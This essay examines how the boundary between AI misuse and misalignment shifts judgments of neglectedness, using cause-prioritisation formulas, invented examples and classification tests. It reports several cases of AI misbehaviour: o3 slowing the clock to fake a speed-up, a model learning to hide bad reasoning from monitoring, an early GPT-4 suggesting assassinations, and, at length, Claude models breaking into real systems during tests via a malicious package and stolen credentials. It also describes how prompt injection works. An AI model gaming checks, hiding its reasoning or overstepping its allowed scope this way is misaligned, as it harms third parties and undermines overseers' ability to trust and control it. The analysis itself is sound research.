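# How the boundary between AI misuse and AI misalignment changes judgments of neglectedness

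## Misuse, misalignment and what neglectedness measures

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often sort them by cause into misuse, in which someone uses an AI system to cause harm, and misalignment, in which the system itself acts against what its makers or legitimate users intend. Philanthropic funders and people choosing a career then ask which of the two is more neglected, meaning which already has fewer people and less money, because they expect an extra worker or dollar to achieve more in the more neglected field. But a lot of work fits in either field, and some of it also fits in fields that existed long before AI.

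*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines alignment as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended. Under that definition, a team at an AI company that trains a chatbot to refuse requests for help making a biological weapon is working on alignment. The developer does not want its chatbot teaching people to make weapons, so a model that refuses is better aligned than one that helps. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists the same refusals among technical ways to reduce misuse. The next entry on its list is biosecurity (protection against dangerous pathogens), with the example of software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. A biosecurity specialist could reasonably count the refusal team's work as biosecurity too, since both measures help prevent an attacker from obtaining a virus.

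Now suppose the company doubles the team. This could be counted as making alignment, misuse prevention or biosecurity less neglected. The label doesn't change the team's work or how much harder that work makes an attack. But a funder may send the next grant to alignment if the growth is reported as misuse prevention, and elsewhere if it is reported as alignment.

### Working definitions

Misuse is harm from AI that a person using the system intends. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has documented people using Claude for recruitment fraud and for developing malware. The fraudster uses the model as a tool and wants the harm, or at least wants the money and accepts the harm.

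Misalignment is an AI system acting against what its developer or legitimate user intends. A chatbot's refusal to help a terrorist doesn't count, because the terrorist is not a legitimate user. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* gives a small example of misalignment. When someone asked OpenAI's model o3 to make a piece of software run faster, it instead made the computer's clock run a thousand times slower, so that the software looked a thousand times faster. A fake speed-up is a minor nuisance, but 80,000 Hours worries about the same fault in systems that ran most of an economy, where it would matter much more.

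Most taxonomies add a third class, though they disagree about what goes in it. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, adds accidents, meaning bad outcomes that the people in power did not want and that happened through error. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, add systemic risks, such as mass unemployment, which arise as AI spreads through an economy or a political system without any one actor intending the result. Guest and colleagues mention but set aside structural risk, which comes from the way AI changes the competitive environment around it. They also use "accident" for any case where an AI system acts in a way that no one intends, which includes most of what Grace would call misalignment. So depending on who drew it up, a budget for "accident risk" may be nearly the same as a budget for misalignment or entirely different from it.

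None of these writers thinks the classes are cleanly separated. Grey and Segerie expect most real harms to combine several causes, and Grace finds the concepts less helpful when thinking about specific scenarios. The working definitions are good enough to state the question, but they will not settle every case.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

The habit of asking which problems are neglected comes largely from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. Its members compare problems on three factors. Scale is how much good solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already gets.

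80,000 Hours treats the pressingness of a problem as the product of importance, neglectedness and tractability, so a problem that scores near zero on one factor gets a low score overall even if it does well on the others. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine would be wonderful, but the laws of physics forbid it, so a shortage of inventors doesn't make it a good use of money. The explainer also acknowledges that very few people ever try to solve the equation. Importance and neglectedness can be calculated at least roughly, but tractability depends on how one thinks the world works, and the explainer reports that arguments about it can get vicious.

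The number of people already working on a problem matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so each further unit of money or labour achieves less than the one before. Economists call this diminishing returns. The explainer gives the hypothetical example of a rich foundation that pays for research into rare diseases in puppies. The foundation will fund the research whether or not the next donor gives, so the next donation pays for a professional puppy cuddler. If the foundation were short of cash, it would spend the same donation on research. In a real case from the explainer, the international body responsible for the ban on biological weapons has an annual budget of $1.8 million, which is smaller than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Extra money there would probably go to monitoring and diplomacy, because such a small budget does not yet cover the essentials.

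There are two ideas in play here, and people slide between them. One is that few people work on a problem. The other is that one more person would achieve a lot. The explainer uses "neglectedness" for the second idea, while many people who cite a headcount have only shown the first. It is clearer to keep the word for the small number of people and dollars, and to treat that number as evidence about the marginal value of the next person or dollar. It is decent evidence, though it can mislead in several ways:

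- A field can be so empty that it has no organisation to give to. A young cause may need someone to found one, and benefit surprisingly little from a donation.
- Doing good has fixed costs. A large malaria charity buys and ships bednets more cheaply than a lone enthusiast who flies out with a suitcase of them, so the next dollar may do more in the bigger operation.
- A crowded field can have an empty corner. The explainer puts climate-related spending at about $600 billion in 2020, and still finds almost nobody in the climate movement paying for right-wing climate advocacy.

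A more basic objection comes from people who put their hopes in mass movements, as many on the left do, including the socialist writer Nathan J. Robinson. They see a movement's size as a reason to join, because small efforts achieve little until enough people push together. If they are right about a problem, the returns to joining rise with the number of people involved over a wide range, and neglect counts against joining. This could well apply to parts of AI policy, where a law needs a coalition behind it. It seems less likely to apply to a technical question that a handful of researchers could answer.

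A problem can be neglected without being a good one for most people to work on. In the 80,000 Hours profile *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar (2025) knows of only a few dozen people working on the risk that a tiny group uses advanced AI to take control of the important decisions about the future. Yet Hadshar advises most readers to bear the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, because nobody knows yet what helps and a clumsy attempt could backfire. For someone well placed to contribute, Hadshar thinks working on it is probably the best option.

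### Which of the two is more neglected?

Among people worried about advanced AI, the most common claim is that misalignment is more neglected than misuse. The main reason to believe this is that many institutions already work against misuse. Fraud and computer intrusion were crimes before chatbots existed, and police pursue them whether or not the culprit used a model. States have built treaties and norms around nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, partly to keep hostile actors from gaining dangerous capabilities. AI companies also want to avoid being associated with an attack. Strauss and colleagues found that when companies do disclose risks, they write almost exclusively about malicious use. Misalignment lacks this established opposition. Police forces have no traditional duty to prevent it, and 80,000 Hours calls loss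 of control the least understood of the risks it discusses.

This argument is fair about motives but weaker about results, because an institution can have every reason to prevent something and still do little. Strauss and colleagues complain that the abuses Anthropic documented did not lead to a proportionate investment in research on safeguards for models already in use. 80,000 Hours observed that users could fairly easily trick models into giving forbidden answers, despite the companies' safeguards. A police force that deals with fraud may have nobody who understands what AI adds to the risk of an engineered virus.

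The opposite claim, that misuse is more neglected, also starts from motives. Companies want AI that does as they intend, because it sells. Guest and colleagues note that alignment work both reduces risk and makes products more useful, often through the same techniques, and that developers already have strong incentives to pursue usefulness. A government that funds alignment work that makes products more useful may therefore add little, or may replace work a company would have done anyway. Strauss and colleagues give this some empirical support. They classified 1,178 safety and reliability papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five leading AI companies and six American universities, and found that the companies' research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release.

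That finding is weaker evidence against the neglectedness of misalignment than it seems. Strauss and colleagues use "alignment" for all training that adjusts a model with human or AI feedback. Developers use this training to make models refuse weapons requests, so part of what looks like corporate attention to alignment may be work on preventing misuse.

In 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, Fenwick and Qureshi (2025) also dispute the substance of the argument that the market may solve the problem. Nobody would buy a house-cleaning robot that also tried to disempower its owner, but they point out that the market rewards robots that appear safe. A sufficiently capable system might hide its goals, and a company racing its rivals might release it in good faith. They cite an OpenAI finding that a model penalised for thinking about bad behaviour could learn to hide the thoughts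 and continue the behaviour.

Commercial pressure probably leads companies to fix the misalignment that customers notice, such as the fake speed-up, but does much less about misalignment that nobody sees. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review of what the companies publish, supports this view. It finds little reason to expect companies to drop the popular topics, which include improving human feedback and testing models for safety. It also describes work that would let a company safely deploy even a misaligned system but would not otherwise make the product more useful. The neglectedness of misalignment therefore depends on whether one counts all work that makes AI behave as intended or only the work that companies would not do for profit.

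The other argument that misuse is neglected is that the misuser could be the head of an AI company or of a state. People discussing misuse in public tend to picture a terrorist or a criminal, whom the company and the state would both oppose. Guest and colleagues call misuse by those in charge the "bad principal" problem: a developer can still misuse an AI system that is aligned with it. Training a public chatbot to refuse harmful requests does little to stop an executive who can order a version that doesn't refuse. Few people have the job of opposing this kind of misuse, and those who would naturally oppose it may work for the misuser. However, Hadshar adds that plenty of people in governments, courts, universities and civil society work against concentrated power in general, so even here the number depends on whether one counts them.

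Progress on one problem is sometimes progress on both. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, regard both risks as severe and in tension with each other, since an AI that faithfully serves people will also serve bad people. Guest and colleagues illustrate this with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that the company never meant to release. It had been trained to be as helpful as possible but not yet to be harmless. When a tester posing as an anti-AI radical asked it how to slow AI progress, it suggested assassinating leading figures in the field, whom it named.

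### Who holds each view

The clearest case on the misalignment side is 80,000 Hours, which publishes a ranked list of the world's most pressing problems. Loss of control of advanced AI ranks first, nearly tied with AI-enabled concentration of power in second and engineered pandemics in third. Malicious actors using AI to create new weapons ranks several places lower. The organisation says it is pretty sure the exact order is wrong in some ways. The ranking also combines all three factors, so a low place does not show that a problem is well funded. When Fenwick and Qureshi argue that work on power-seeking AI is neglected, they compare it with climate change and environmental protection, not with misuse.

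The opposite view has fewer published defenders. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, a forum post addressed to a philanthropic fund, argues that the misalignment of advanced systems becomes the deciding danger only after humanity survives people deliberately doing harm with AI just short of general intelligence (the ability to do the full range of human tasks). The post therefore calls surviving deliberate harm "more worthy of investment" today. This argument is about the size and timing of the threat, so it could be correct even if misuse already had ten times the staff.

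No published ranking seems to give neglectedness figures for both misuse and misalignment. 80,000 Hours again comes closest. It gives figures of roughly 1,000 people working on alignment and control and only tens on AI-enabled power concentration, but its guide to catastrophic misuse gives no figure. Under the working definition, a leader who uses AI to seize power is misusing it, so part of misuse looks far more neglected than misalignment on 80,000 Hours' numbers. Grey and Segerie classify power concentration as a systemic risk, and under their scheme none of those numbers measure work on misuse.

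### The order of the comparison

Anyone making or checking the comparison should start with the formula, because it determines what a headcount can show about the value of the next worker. It is best to sort the harms next, before looking at any budgets. Otherwise, they will be tempted to put each borderline case wherever it supports the answer they prefer.

Work on misuse and work on misalignment can be counted separately only once the boundary between them is clear, and the rule for what to count needs as much care as the arithmetic. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* put the number of people working on the problem at 300. It counted only those working directly on AI safety, which excluded even the time spent writing the article. A looser rule would have given a higher number for the same group of researchers.

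Work that reduces both risks, such as the refusal team's, needs its own rule. The analyst can count it under one category, count it under both, or split it between them. The last step is to redraw the boundary in other reasonable places, recalculate each time, and check whether the same category is still the more neglected.

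## How a category's boundary enters the calculation

Nobody can directly observe how much good another dollar would do against misuse or misalignment, so 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks that figure into the usual three factors, which people can estimate one at a time. The philosopher William MacAskill has defined them as ratios, and Michael Plant, in *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation*, writes the result as an equation:

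Good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The ratios on the right are, in order, scale, tractability (which 80,000 Hours calls solvability) and neglectedness. The percentage of the problem solved is the denominator of the first ratio and the numerator of the second, so it cancels. The percentage increase in resources cancels in the same way, leaving good done per extra dollar.

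Let R be the resources a problem currently receives, in dollars per year. An extra dollar increases that budget by a fraction 1/R, or one part in a million if R is $1 million, so the neglectedness term is 1/R. (Writing the increase as a percentage multiplies this by 100, which cancels against the percentage in the scale term.) A boundary that includes more people's work raises R. It usually raises scale too, because a wider category contains more harm.

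The choice of middle terms matters, even though they cancel, because people can estimate some better than others. Critics have complained that the cancelling makes the exercise empty, and that one could just as well multiply and divide by the number of dragons in *Game of Thrones*, but that number would not make the estimate any easier. It is very hard to say what $1,000 would achieve in technical AI safety, and a bit easier to count the researchers and guess what share of the problem twice as many would solve. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains that 80,000 Hours now defines tractability by that doubling, instead of the qualitative score it used earlier.

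### Logarithmic returns

Turning the three ratios into a formula requires an assumption about how progress depends on money. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means each doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem. Going from $1 million to $2 million then achieves as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion.

Let S be the scale of the problem and k its tractability. Logarithmic returns say that the share of the problem solved is k ln R plus a constant, where ln is the natural logarithm. A doubling of R solves about 0.69k of the problem, because ln 2 is about 0.69. If a doubling would solve 1%, then k is about 0.014. The slope of k ln R is k/R, so one more dollar solves a share k/R of a problem worth S, and

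marginal value = kS/R.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, gives a reason to expect something like this in a field that contains many different problems. Suppose the problems range widely in difficulty, with roughly equal numbers costing around $1 million, $10 million and $100 million to solve. Suppose also that the hard problems are no more valuable than the easy ones, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. If people solve the easiest problems first, each new batch will cost about ten times as much as the last and do about the same amount of good.

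There is some evidence that returns are logarithmic. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly, while the resources used to develop them have grown exponentially. Cotton-Barratt cautions that the exhaustion of easy discoveries may not fully explain this, and expects the logarithmic rule to fail at the very start and end of a field. Early returns may be higher than the rule implies, and late returns may be lower.

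If k is a problem's tractability at its current level of spending, kS/R gives the marginal value for any smooth curve, not only a logarithmic one. Using a logarithmic curve means also assuming that k stays the same as R grows. Analysts rely on that assumption when they use the same k for a tiny field and an enormous one, and this causes much of the trouble with boundaries.

### What happens when two parts merge

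Take a category with two parts, whose scales are S1 and S2 and whose resources are R1 and R2, and suppose that k is the same in both. Their marginal values are kS1/R1 and kS2/R2. An analyst who merges them adds the scales, adds the resources and gets

k(S1 + S2)/(R1 + R2).

This figure lies between the two separate ones, or equals both if they are equal. Suppose we split one dollar between the two parts in the same proportions as existing money. The first part gets R1/(R1 + R2) of the dollar. Money there does kS1/R1 of good per dollar, so this portion does kS1/(R1 + R2). The second portion likewise does kS2/(R1 + R2), and the two add up to the merged figure. The merged figure is therefore an average of the two marginal values, weighted by how much money each part already receives.

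So the merged figure is correct for a funder whose money will spread over the category as existing money does. A government that raises the budget of every security agency by 1% is in roughly this position. The figure is wrong for a funder who can choose which part to support, because that funder can have the higher of the two values. Merging is harmless to both only when the parts already have equal marginal value. (Unequal tractability doesn't change this, as long as the merged category gets the average of the two values of k, weighted by scale.)

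The merged figure is also the marginal value of a dollar when the category's money is divided optimally between its two parts. With logarithmic returns and equal k, the best division funds each part in proportion to its scale, and an extra dollar to either part then has a marginal value of k(S1 + S2)/(R1 + R2). An analyst who gives the merged figure to a funder who can choose between the parts is in effect assuming that everyone else has already divided the money this way.

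Some funders try to divide their money so that marginal returns are equal across areas. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes how the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, moves money towards the areas where an extra dollar does the most good. In Oehlsen's hypothetical example, a grantmaker choosing between malaria treatment in Africa and childhood cancer treatment in the United States would fund malaria treatment until the next dollar saved no more children there than it would in cancer treatment. But no existing philanthropy is large enough to reach that point. It would be surprising if marginal returns had become equal by accident across the parts of AI risk, which depend on companies, governments and donors with different aims.

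The averaging also explains a bias that 80,000 Hours warns about. Carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, so malaria looks more pressing than global health, which contains it. If marginal values differ within a broad category, at least one part must be above the average. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that someone who wants a cause to look good could search for that part and compare it with the whole of a rival cause.

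### An example with invented numbers

Every number in the following table is invented. Scale is in arbitrary units of good, and the table leaves out k because it is the same throughout. "General security" means work that already existed before AI to prevent crime, computer intrusion and disease. Its scale covers all the harm this work is meant to prevent, whether or not AI is involved.

| Category | Scale (S) | Resources (R), $bn a year | S/R |
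|---|---|---|---|
| AI-specific misuse safeguards | 30 | 0.2 | 150 |
| General security | 5 | 200 | 0.025 |
| Misuse, with both parts merged | 35 | 200.2 | about 0.17 |
| Misalignment | 60 | 0.6 | 100 |

Misuse scores 150 to misalignment's 100 if it includes only AI-specific safeguards, but 0.17 to 100 if it also includes general security. Changing the boundary moves misuse from first to last, even though the projects and their funding stay the same.

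If a dollar is split across the merged category in proportion to existing spending, about a tenth of a cent goes to AI-specific safeguards and the rest to general security. That tenth of a cent produces most of the good, about 0.15 of the 0.17. A funder who looked only at the merged figure would conclude that misuse is a poor use of money, even though it contains the best opportunity in the table. The 0.17 would be the right figure for this funder only if about $172 billion of the $200.2 billion were already in AI-specific safeguards.

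The boundary also changes how confident an analyst would be in the answer. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a logarithmic scale on which two points mean a factor of ten. It treats a gap of three points or less as more of a close call and is reasonably confident in a gap of four or more. Misuse leads by about a third of a point under the narrow boundary, which is far too close to call, but misalignment leads by about five and a half points under the broad one. An analyst who followed this rule of thumb would be fairly sure that misalignment deserved the money, almost entirely because of the decision to include general security.

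### Counting money broadly and harm narrowly

One could reasonably keep the scale of AI misuse at 30, since most burglaries and hospital infections have nothing to do with AI. But then the money spent on preventing them should be left out too. A common mistake is to exclude the harm but still count the money, which gives 30/200.2, or about 0.15.

This is close to the 0.17 in the table only because general security has such a small scale in the example. If its scale were 5,000 instead of 5, the merged figure would rise to about 25, while the mismatched one would stay at 0.15 because it leaves out the good that general security does. If the analyst meant to evaluate AI-specific safeguards alone, 0.15 is a thousand times too low at either scale. The mistake can also make the figure too high. Someone who counts all 35 units of harm for misuse but only the $0.2 billion of dedicated money gets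 175.

80,000 Hours' remedy is to assess scale and neglectedness together and make sure both describe the same problem. This is easy to forget when the two estimates come from different sources, as they often do. For example, a threat assessment may define misuse as catastrophic attacks using AI, while a spending report may define it as everything a government does about security.

A narrow count of money leaves out general work that reduces some AI misuse. 80,000 Hours discusses the same problem for ageing. Few people directly research ways to prevent ageing, and the much larger field of biomedical research is probably responsible for most of the progress. 80,000 Hours usually counts only the direct effort and adjusts tractability, because doubling a small direct effort will solve less of the problem if people in neighbouring fields have already tried many of the promising ideas. The alternative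 is to include indirect effort in R, weighted by how much it helps. 80,000 Hours expects either method to give roughly the same answer if the analyst is consistent.

Suppose, in the invented example, that the $200 billion spent on general security does as much against AI misuse as $0.6 billion of dedicated safeguards would. Effective resources are then $0.8 billion, and the value per dollar is 30/0.8, or 37.5. An analyst who keeps R at $0.2 billion has to lower tractability instead, because a 1% increase in dedicated money is only a 0.25% increase in effective effort. Tractability falls to a quarter of its former value, which reduces the value per dollar from 150 to the same 37.5. Either way, misuse now ranks below misalignment. The 150 in the table was correct only if general security did nothing about AI misuse, or if the tractability estimate had already allowed for what it did.

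### Halstead's ratio and Plant's objections

John Halstead, another effective altruist, had criticised the same framework before Plant published his analysis. Halstead argues that anyone who knows all three factors, as 80,000 Hours defines them, already knows what another dollar would achieve, so there is no reason to work out neglectedness separately. He prefers to estimate the value of the next dollar directly where possible, and to define tractability as the share of a problem solved per extra unit of resources. Neglectedness then becomes one of several things that affect tractability.

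When a direct estimate is too hard, Halstead proposes first ranking problems by the ratio of their importance to the resources they receive (S/R). The analyst then considers other factors that affect progress (k), such as political opposition, economic incentives and the need for coordination, and judges whether any are strong enough to overturn the first ranking. The last column of the invented table shows Halstead's first step.

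Plant objected to the ratio on two grounds. A problem that nobody works on has an R of zero, so it scores infinitely high, and the division of the world into problems is arbitrary. Plant combines these objections in an example where helping any poor person is equally cost-effective. Poverty as a whole receives a lot of money and might score badly. But one can pick out a single person who gets no aid, call helping that person a separate cause, and give it an infinite score, even though, by assumption, helping that person is no more cost-effective than helping any other poor person.

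Both points have fair replies. The infinity is an extreme case, and economists still use price elasticities, which break down in the same way. 80,000 Hours avoids it by assuming that every problem receives at least $1 million a year, unless a thorough search shows otherwise, because even obscure problems usually attract someone. As for arbitrary divisions, comparing malaria with diabetes still seems meaningful, even though diseases could be divided differently.

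Plant is right about the infinity, at least as an objection to ranking by S/R alone. The first dollar given to the unaided person is an infinite percentage increase, but each percentage point of that increase solves almost none of the problem. In the full formula these effects offset each other, leaving the ordinary value of helping a poor person. The infinite score comes from leaving out k. *A cause can be too neglected*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that the model breaks for totally new causes because the percentage increase is infinite. The $1 million floor avoids division by zero, but it doesn't give the right value. It would make one person's poverty look like a terrible cause, because the good at stake is tiny compared with the assumed budget. An analyst who splits AI misuse into finer topics until one has no staff is repeating Plant's example, and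 needs to estimate k separately for the empty topic.

The merging result supports only part of the objection that divisions are arbitrary. Rankings do depend on where people draw the lines when marginal values differ within a category. But if k is correct for each part, splitting a category never makes the figures wrong. It replaces an average with its components, which helps a funder who can fund the parts separately and makes no difference to one who can't. In the poverty case, every part has the same marginal value, so a correct calculation gives the same answer however one divides people up. Plant's example is therefore a stronger argument against using S/R with a fixed k than against dividing the world into problems.

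Plant's analysis also suggests a different use for categories. On this view, calling poverty a higher priority than climate change means that the best known ways of reducing poverty beat the best known ways of limiting climate change. Someone choosing a holiday can similarly rule out a few countries quickly, but eventually has to visit a particular place rather than an average of the country. If people compared misuse and misalignment this way, adding general security to misuse would not matter in the invented example, since the 150 would still be there.

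People tend to rank the categories first, and Plant worries that they then discard those that seem to hold nothing valuable and never look at them again. *Doing Prioritization Better* similarly argues that ranking causes can lead people to dismiss entire classes of projects because of their category, and points out that causes needn't be mutually exclusive or cover everything. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* recommends paying more attention to the neglectedness of solutions, but admits that this is harder. There are more solutions than problems, and nobody has thought of some of them yet. People keep using categories partly because they make the list short enough to manage.

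### Whether returns diminish at all

Other critics of neglectedness dispute the assumption of diminishing returns. Work on some problems yields almost no benefit until it is finished. Eliminating an infectious disease may be like this, and so may making advanced AI safe, if a system that is nearly safe is as dangerous as one that isn't safe at all. If such a problem takes a fixed amount of work, every hour of that work is equally necessary, and it makes no sense to say that the early hours took the best opportunities.

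This is a good objection when people know how much work the problem needs, but usually they don't. Cotton-Barratt argues that the expected benefits of working on a single problem of unknown difficulty should often be roughly logarithmic too. If the required effort is as likely to lie between $1 million and $2 million as between $1 billion and $2 billion, each doubling of the budget adds the same amount to the chance of success.

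The critics also doubt that people take the best opportunities first. One of them went through Wikipedia's list of British animal charities and found that only four out of 76 seemed to focus on factory farming, which many effective altruists consider the most important problem in animal welfare. Security spending may well have similar gaps, because agencies set their budgets for many reasons besides how much good each dollar does.

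Cotton-Barratt modelled an extreme version of this, in which people know nothing about the problems and work on all of them equally. Returns still diminish, because the easy problems are solved first, but more slowly. In a simulation with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, doubling the resources from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the value of the next unit by a factor of about 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would have halved it. Poor choices within a field therefore weaken the case for favouring neglected problems but don't remove it.

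How quickly returns diminish can decide a close comparison. In the invented example, misalignment has twice the scale of AI-specific misuse and three times the money. If marginal value falls in proportion to 1/R, tripling the money divides the value of the next dollar by three, so misuse ranks first. But Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found a logarithmic pattern only in mature fields. In new fields, the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total. If progress in both AI fields followed a square-root curve of the same shape, tripling the money would divide the value of the next dollar by only about 1.7, and misalignment would rank first even under the narrow boundary.

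According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Open Philanthropy treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but it modelled the returns of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, with a curve that flattens more slowly. On that curve, tripling the money divides the value of the next dollar by about 1.5, so misalignment again ranks first. Both AI fields are young, so the logarithm may well be the wrong choice for them. A lead as small as 150 to 100 is therefore weak evidence about which field should rank first, even when everyone agrees on the boundary.

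## Deciding whether a harm is misuse or misalignment

Most people sort harms into misuse and misalignment by intent, but they don't always mean the same party's intent. There are at least four tests a classifier could apply:

- The outcome test: who wanted the harm? If a person did, it is misuse. If only the AI system did, it is misalignment.
- The intention test: whose wishes did the system go against? The working definition of misalignment covers the developer and any legitimate user. Some people would add the public.
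- The adversary test: did someone set out to make the system do harm? If so, it is misuse. If not, the system failed by itself.
- The knowledge test: did the system know that the people in charge of it didn't want the act? If it knew, it is misaligned. If it didn't, it made a mistake.

When OpenAI's o3 slowed the computer's clock to make a program seem faster, that was misalignment under all four tests, assuming the model knew what the user really wanted. But the tests give different answers even for ordinary fraud. If a fraudster gets a chatbot to write scam emails, that is misuse under the outcome test, because the fraudster wants the harm. Under the intention test it is also misalignment, because the developer didn't want the chatbot to help. The two working definitions therefore overlap whenever a public chatbot complies with a request its developer meant it to refuse.

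### Drawing the line at an adversary

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defends a version of the adversary test. It uses "safety" for protection against unintended harm, including harm from misaligned objectives, and "security" for protection against deliberate attacks. It separates the two because they need different tools. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. A checksum, which is a number calculated from the message, lets Bob detect accidental changes. But it won't stop Eve, who can alter the message and calculate a new number to match. Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob so that he can detect Eve's changes too.

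Lin and colleagues hope that a clear line between "security" and "safety" will help foundations and funding agencies allocate money. But a funder can't treat "security" as misuse and "safety" as misalignment, because Lin and colleagues put some misuse in each category. Their safety example is a user relying on wrong medical advice that a chatbot gave because of gaps in its training data. Their security example is an attacker manipulating a chatbot into bypassing its safety filters and writing malicious code. The first example isn't misuse under the working definition, because the user intended no harm.

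Their distinction between safety and security also splits the work of a team that trains a model to refuse weapons requests. For chatbots, they count avoiding inherently harmful instructions as safety and defending against people who trick the model into bypassing its filters as security, though the same team probably does both.

The fraudster who gets help without tricking the AI is harder to classify. Lin and colleagues formally define security as resilience to attacks on an AI system's data, algorithms or operations, and this fraudster attacks none of them. They define safety as avoiding unintended harm, but the fraudster intends the harm. They say elsewhere that security covers deliberate misuse, so they presumably mean it to include this case. But an analyst who sorted budgets by the formal definitions alone could leave out a very common kind of misuse.

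### Bob's business

Grace thinks it can be a mistake to trace an outcome to one party's values. Suppose Bob's business will thrive if he buys an AI system that plans business strategy, and struggle if he doesn't. Bob suspects that if people keep buying such systems, the systems will control everything within several hundred years. He buys one anyway, much as businesses buy petrol vehicles even when their owners believe climate change will be a catastrophe. The systems eventually take over and spend all the resources in the universe on keeping many twenty-first-century businesses thriving.

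Grace calls a harm misuse if the people involved wanted it, and misalignment if the AI wanted it and its human creators didn't. The AI systems wanted this future, which suggests misalignment. But Bob knowingly preferred it to a long human future with a weaker business, which sounds like misuse. The outcome may also have been an accident by the legislators or developers who let Bob decide. Grace concludes that it required both a misuser and a misaligned AI.

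This is a good argument against insisting on one label. If misuse and misalignment were both necessary for the disaster, fixing either would have prevented it, and work on either should get credit. It is less clear that Bob is a misuser. Like a fraudster who only wants the money, Bob accepts a harm, but one more purchase makes almost no difference to whether AI systems take over. If accepting such a remote harm counts as misuse, then misuse includes much of ordinary commerce.

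The intention test gives yet another answer. Bob's system does what Bob wants, so only the public can complain. A company selling such systems would benefit from that reading, because its product did what the customer asked, and it would also benefit from blaming Bob. Calling the outcome misalignment puts the responsibility back on the company.

### An outsider's instructions

In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in text, such as a web page or an email, that an AI assistant will read while working for someone else. If the attack works, the assistant follows the outsider's instructions and may reveal its user's private information.

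The attacker wanted the harm and set out to cause it, so this is misuse under the outcome and adversary tests. The assistant also acted against its legitimate user, which makes it misalignment under the intention test. Under the knowledge test it is usually a mistake, since the assistant may take the text for a genuine instruction. Lin and colleagues treat prompt injection as a security breach that can lead to a safety failure. They add that a model may be easier to manipulate because poorly aligned objectives have made it too trusting.

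A single research team can end up using both labels. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) classified 9,001 AI incidents from public databases to see whether companies had warned investors about such risks. Its coding rules put prompt injection under attacks on AI systems, which the paper then groups with errors and malfunctions as "system failures". Coders also record whether the harm came from misuse, and the rules count an attacker who acts through the system as a misuser. A coder could follow the rules correctly and record one attack as both a system failure and misuse by a third party.

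Calling a harm misuse or misalignment affects who looks responsible. A developer would rather blame a criminal than admit that its assistant can't tell whose instructions to follow. The label also affects budgets, since a security team and an alignment team could each claim the work of fixing the assistant.

### Claude's break-ins

In 2026 Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The model's task in each test was to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve hidden information. The instructions didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack. According to them, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them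 to enter a security company's database.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were attacking a simulation. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that covered a fourth incident and called the conduct misaligned. It found that the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. It found no sign that they pursued any goal beyond the one they were given.

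Nobody wanted these organisations attacked, so in Grace's terms the incidents look like accidents. But under the intention test the models were misaligned, because they went against the wishes of their developer, which was also the user who set the task.

The knowledge test contributed most to the difference between the July and September labels, and its result varies by model. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet and stopped when it realised its mistake, although in most reruns it carried on. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Stronger hints that the internet was real had little effect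 on its behaviour, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop.

Anthropic's researchers had full transcripts, could rerun the models from any point and could examine their internal activity, but they still sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Someone classifying an incident from a news report has almost no chance of applying the knowledge test reliably.

A human instruction to attack doesn't settle whether a harm is misuse or misalignment either. Also in September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported on people who tried to use Claude for malicious purposes, including cyber operations. If a criminal tells Claude to break into a company, Anthropic calls it misuse. In the tests, a human also told Claude to break into a target, but didn't want it to break into a real company.

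"Operational failure" directs attention to the people who set up the test, including an outside contractor, while "misalignment" directs it to how Anthropic trains its models. The September label is more credible because it is less flattering to Anthropic's product. But it was also somewhat useful to Anthropic, which cites the difficulty of the problem as a reason for a coordinated slowdown in AI development, a policy it already supported. Anthropic's response included more alignment training and better-isolated test machines, so an analyst who counted all of it as spending on misalignment would be including some fairly ordinary computer security.

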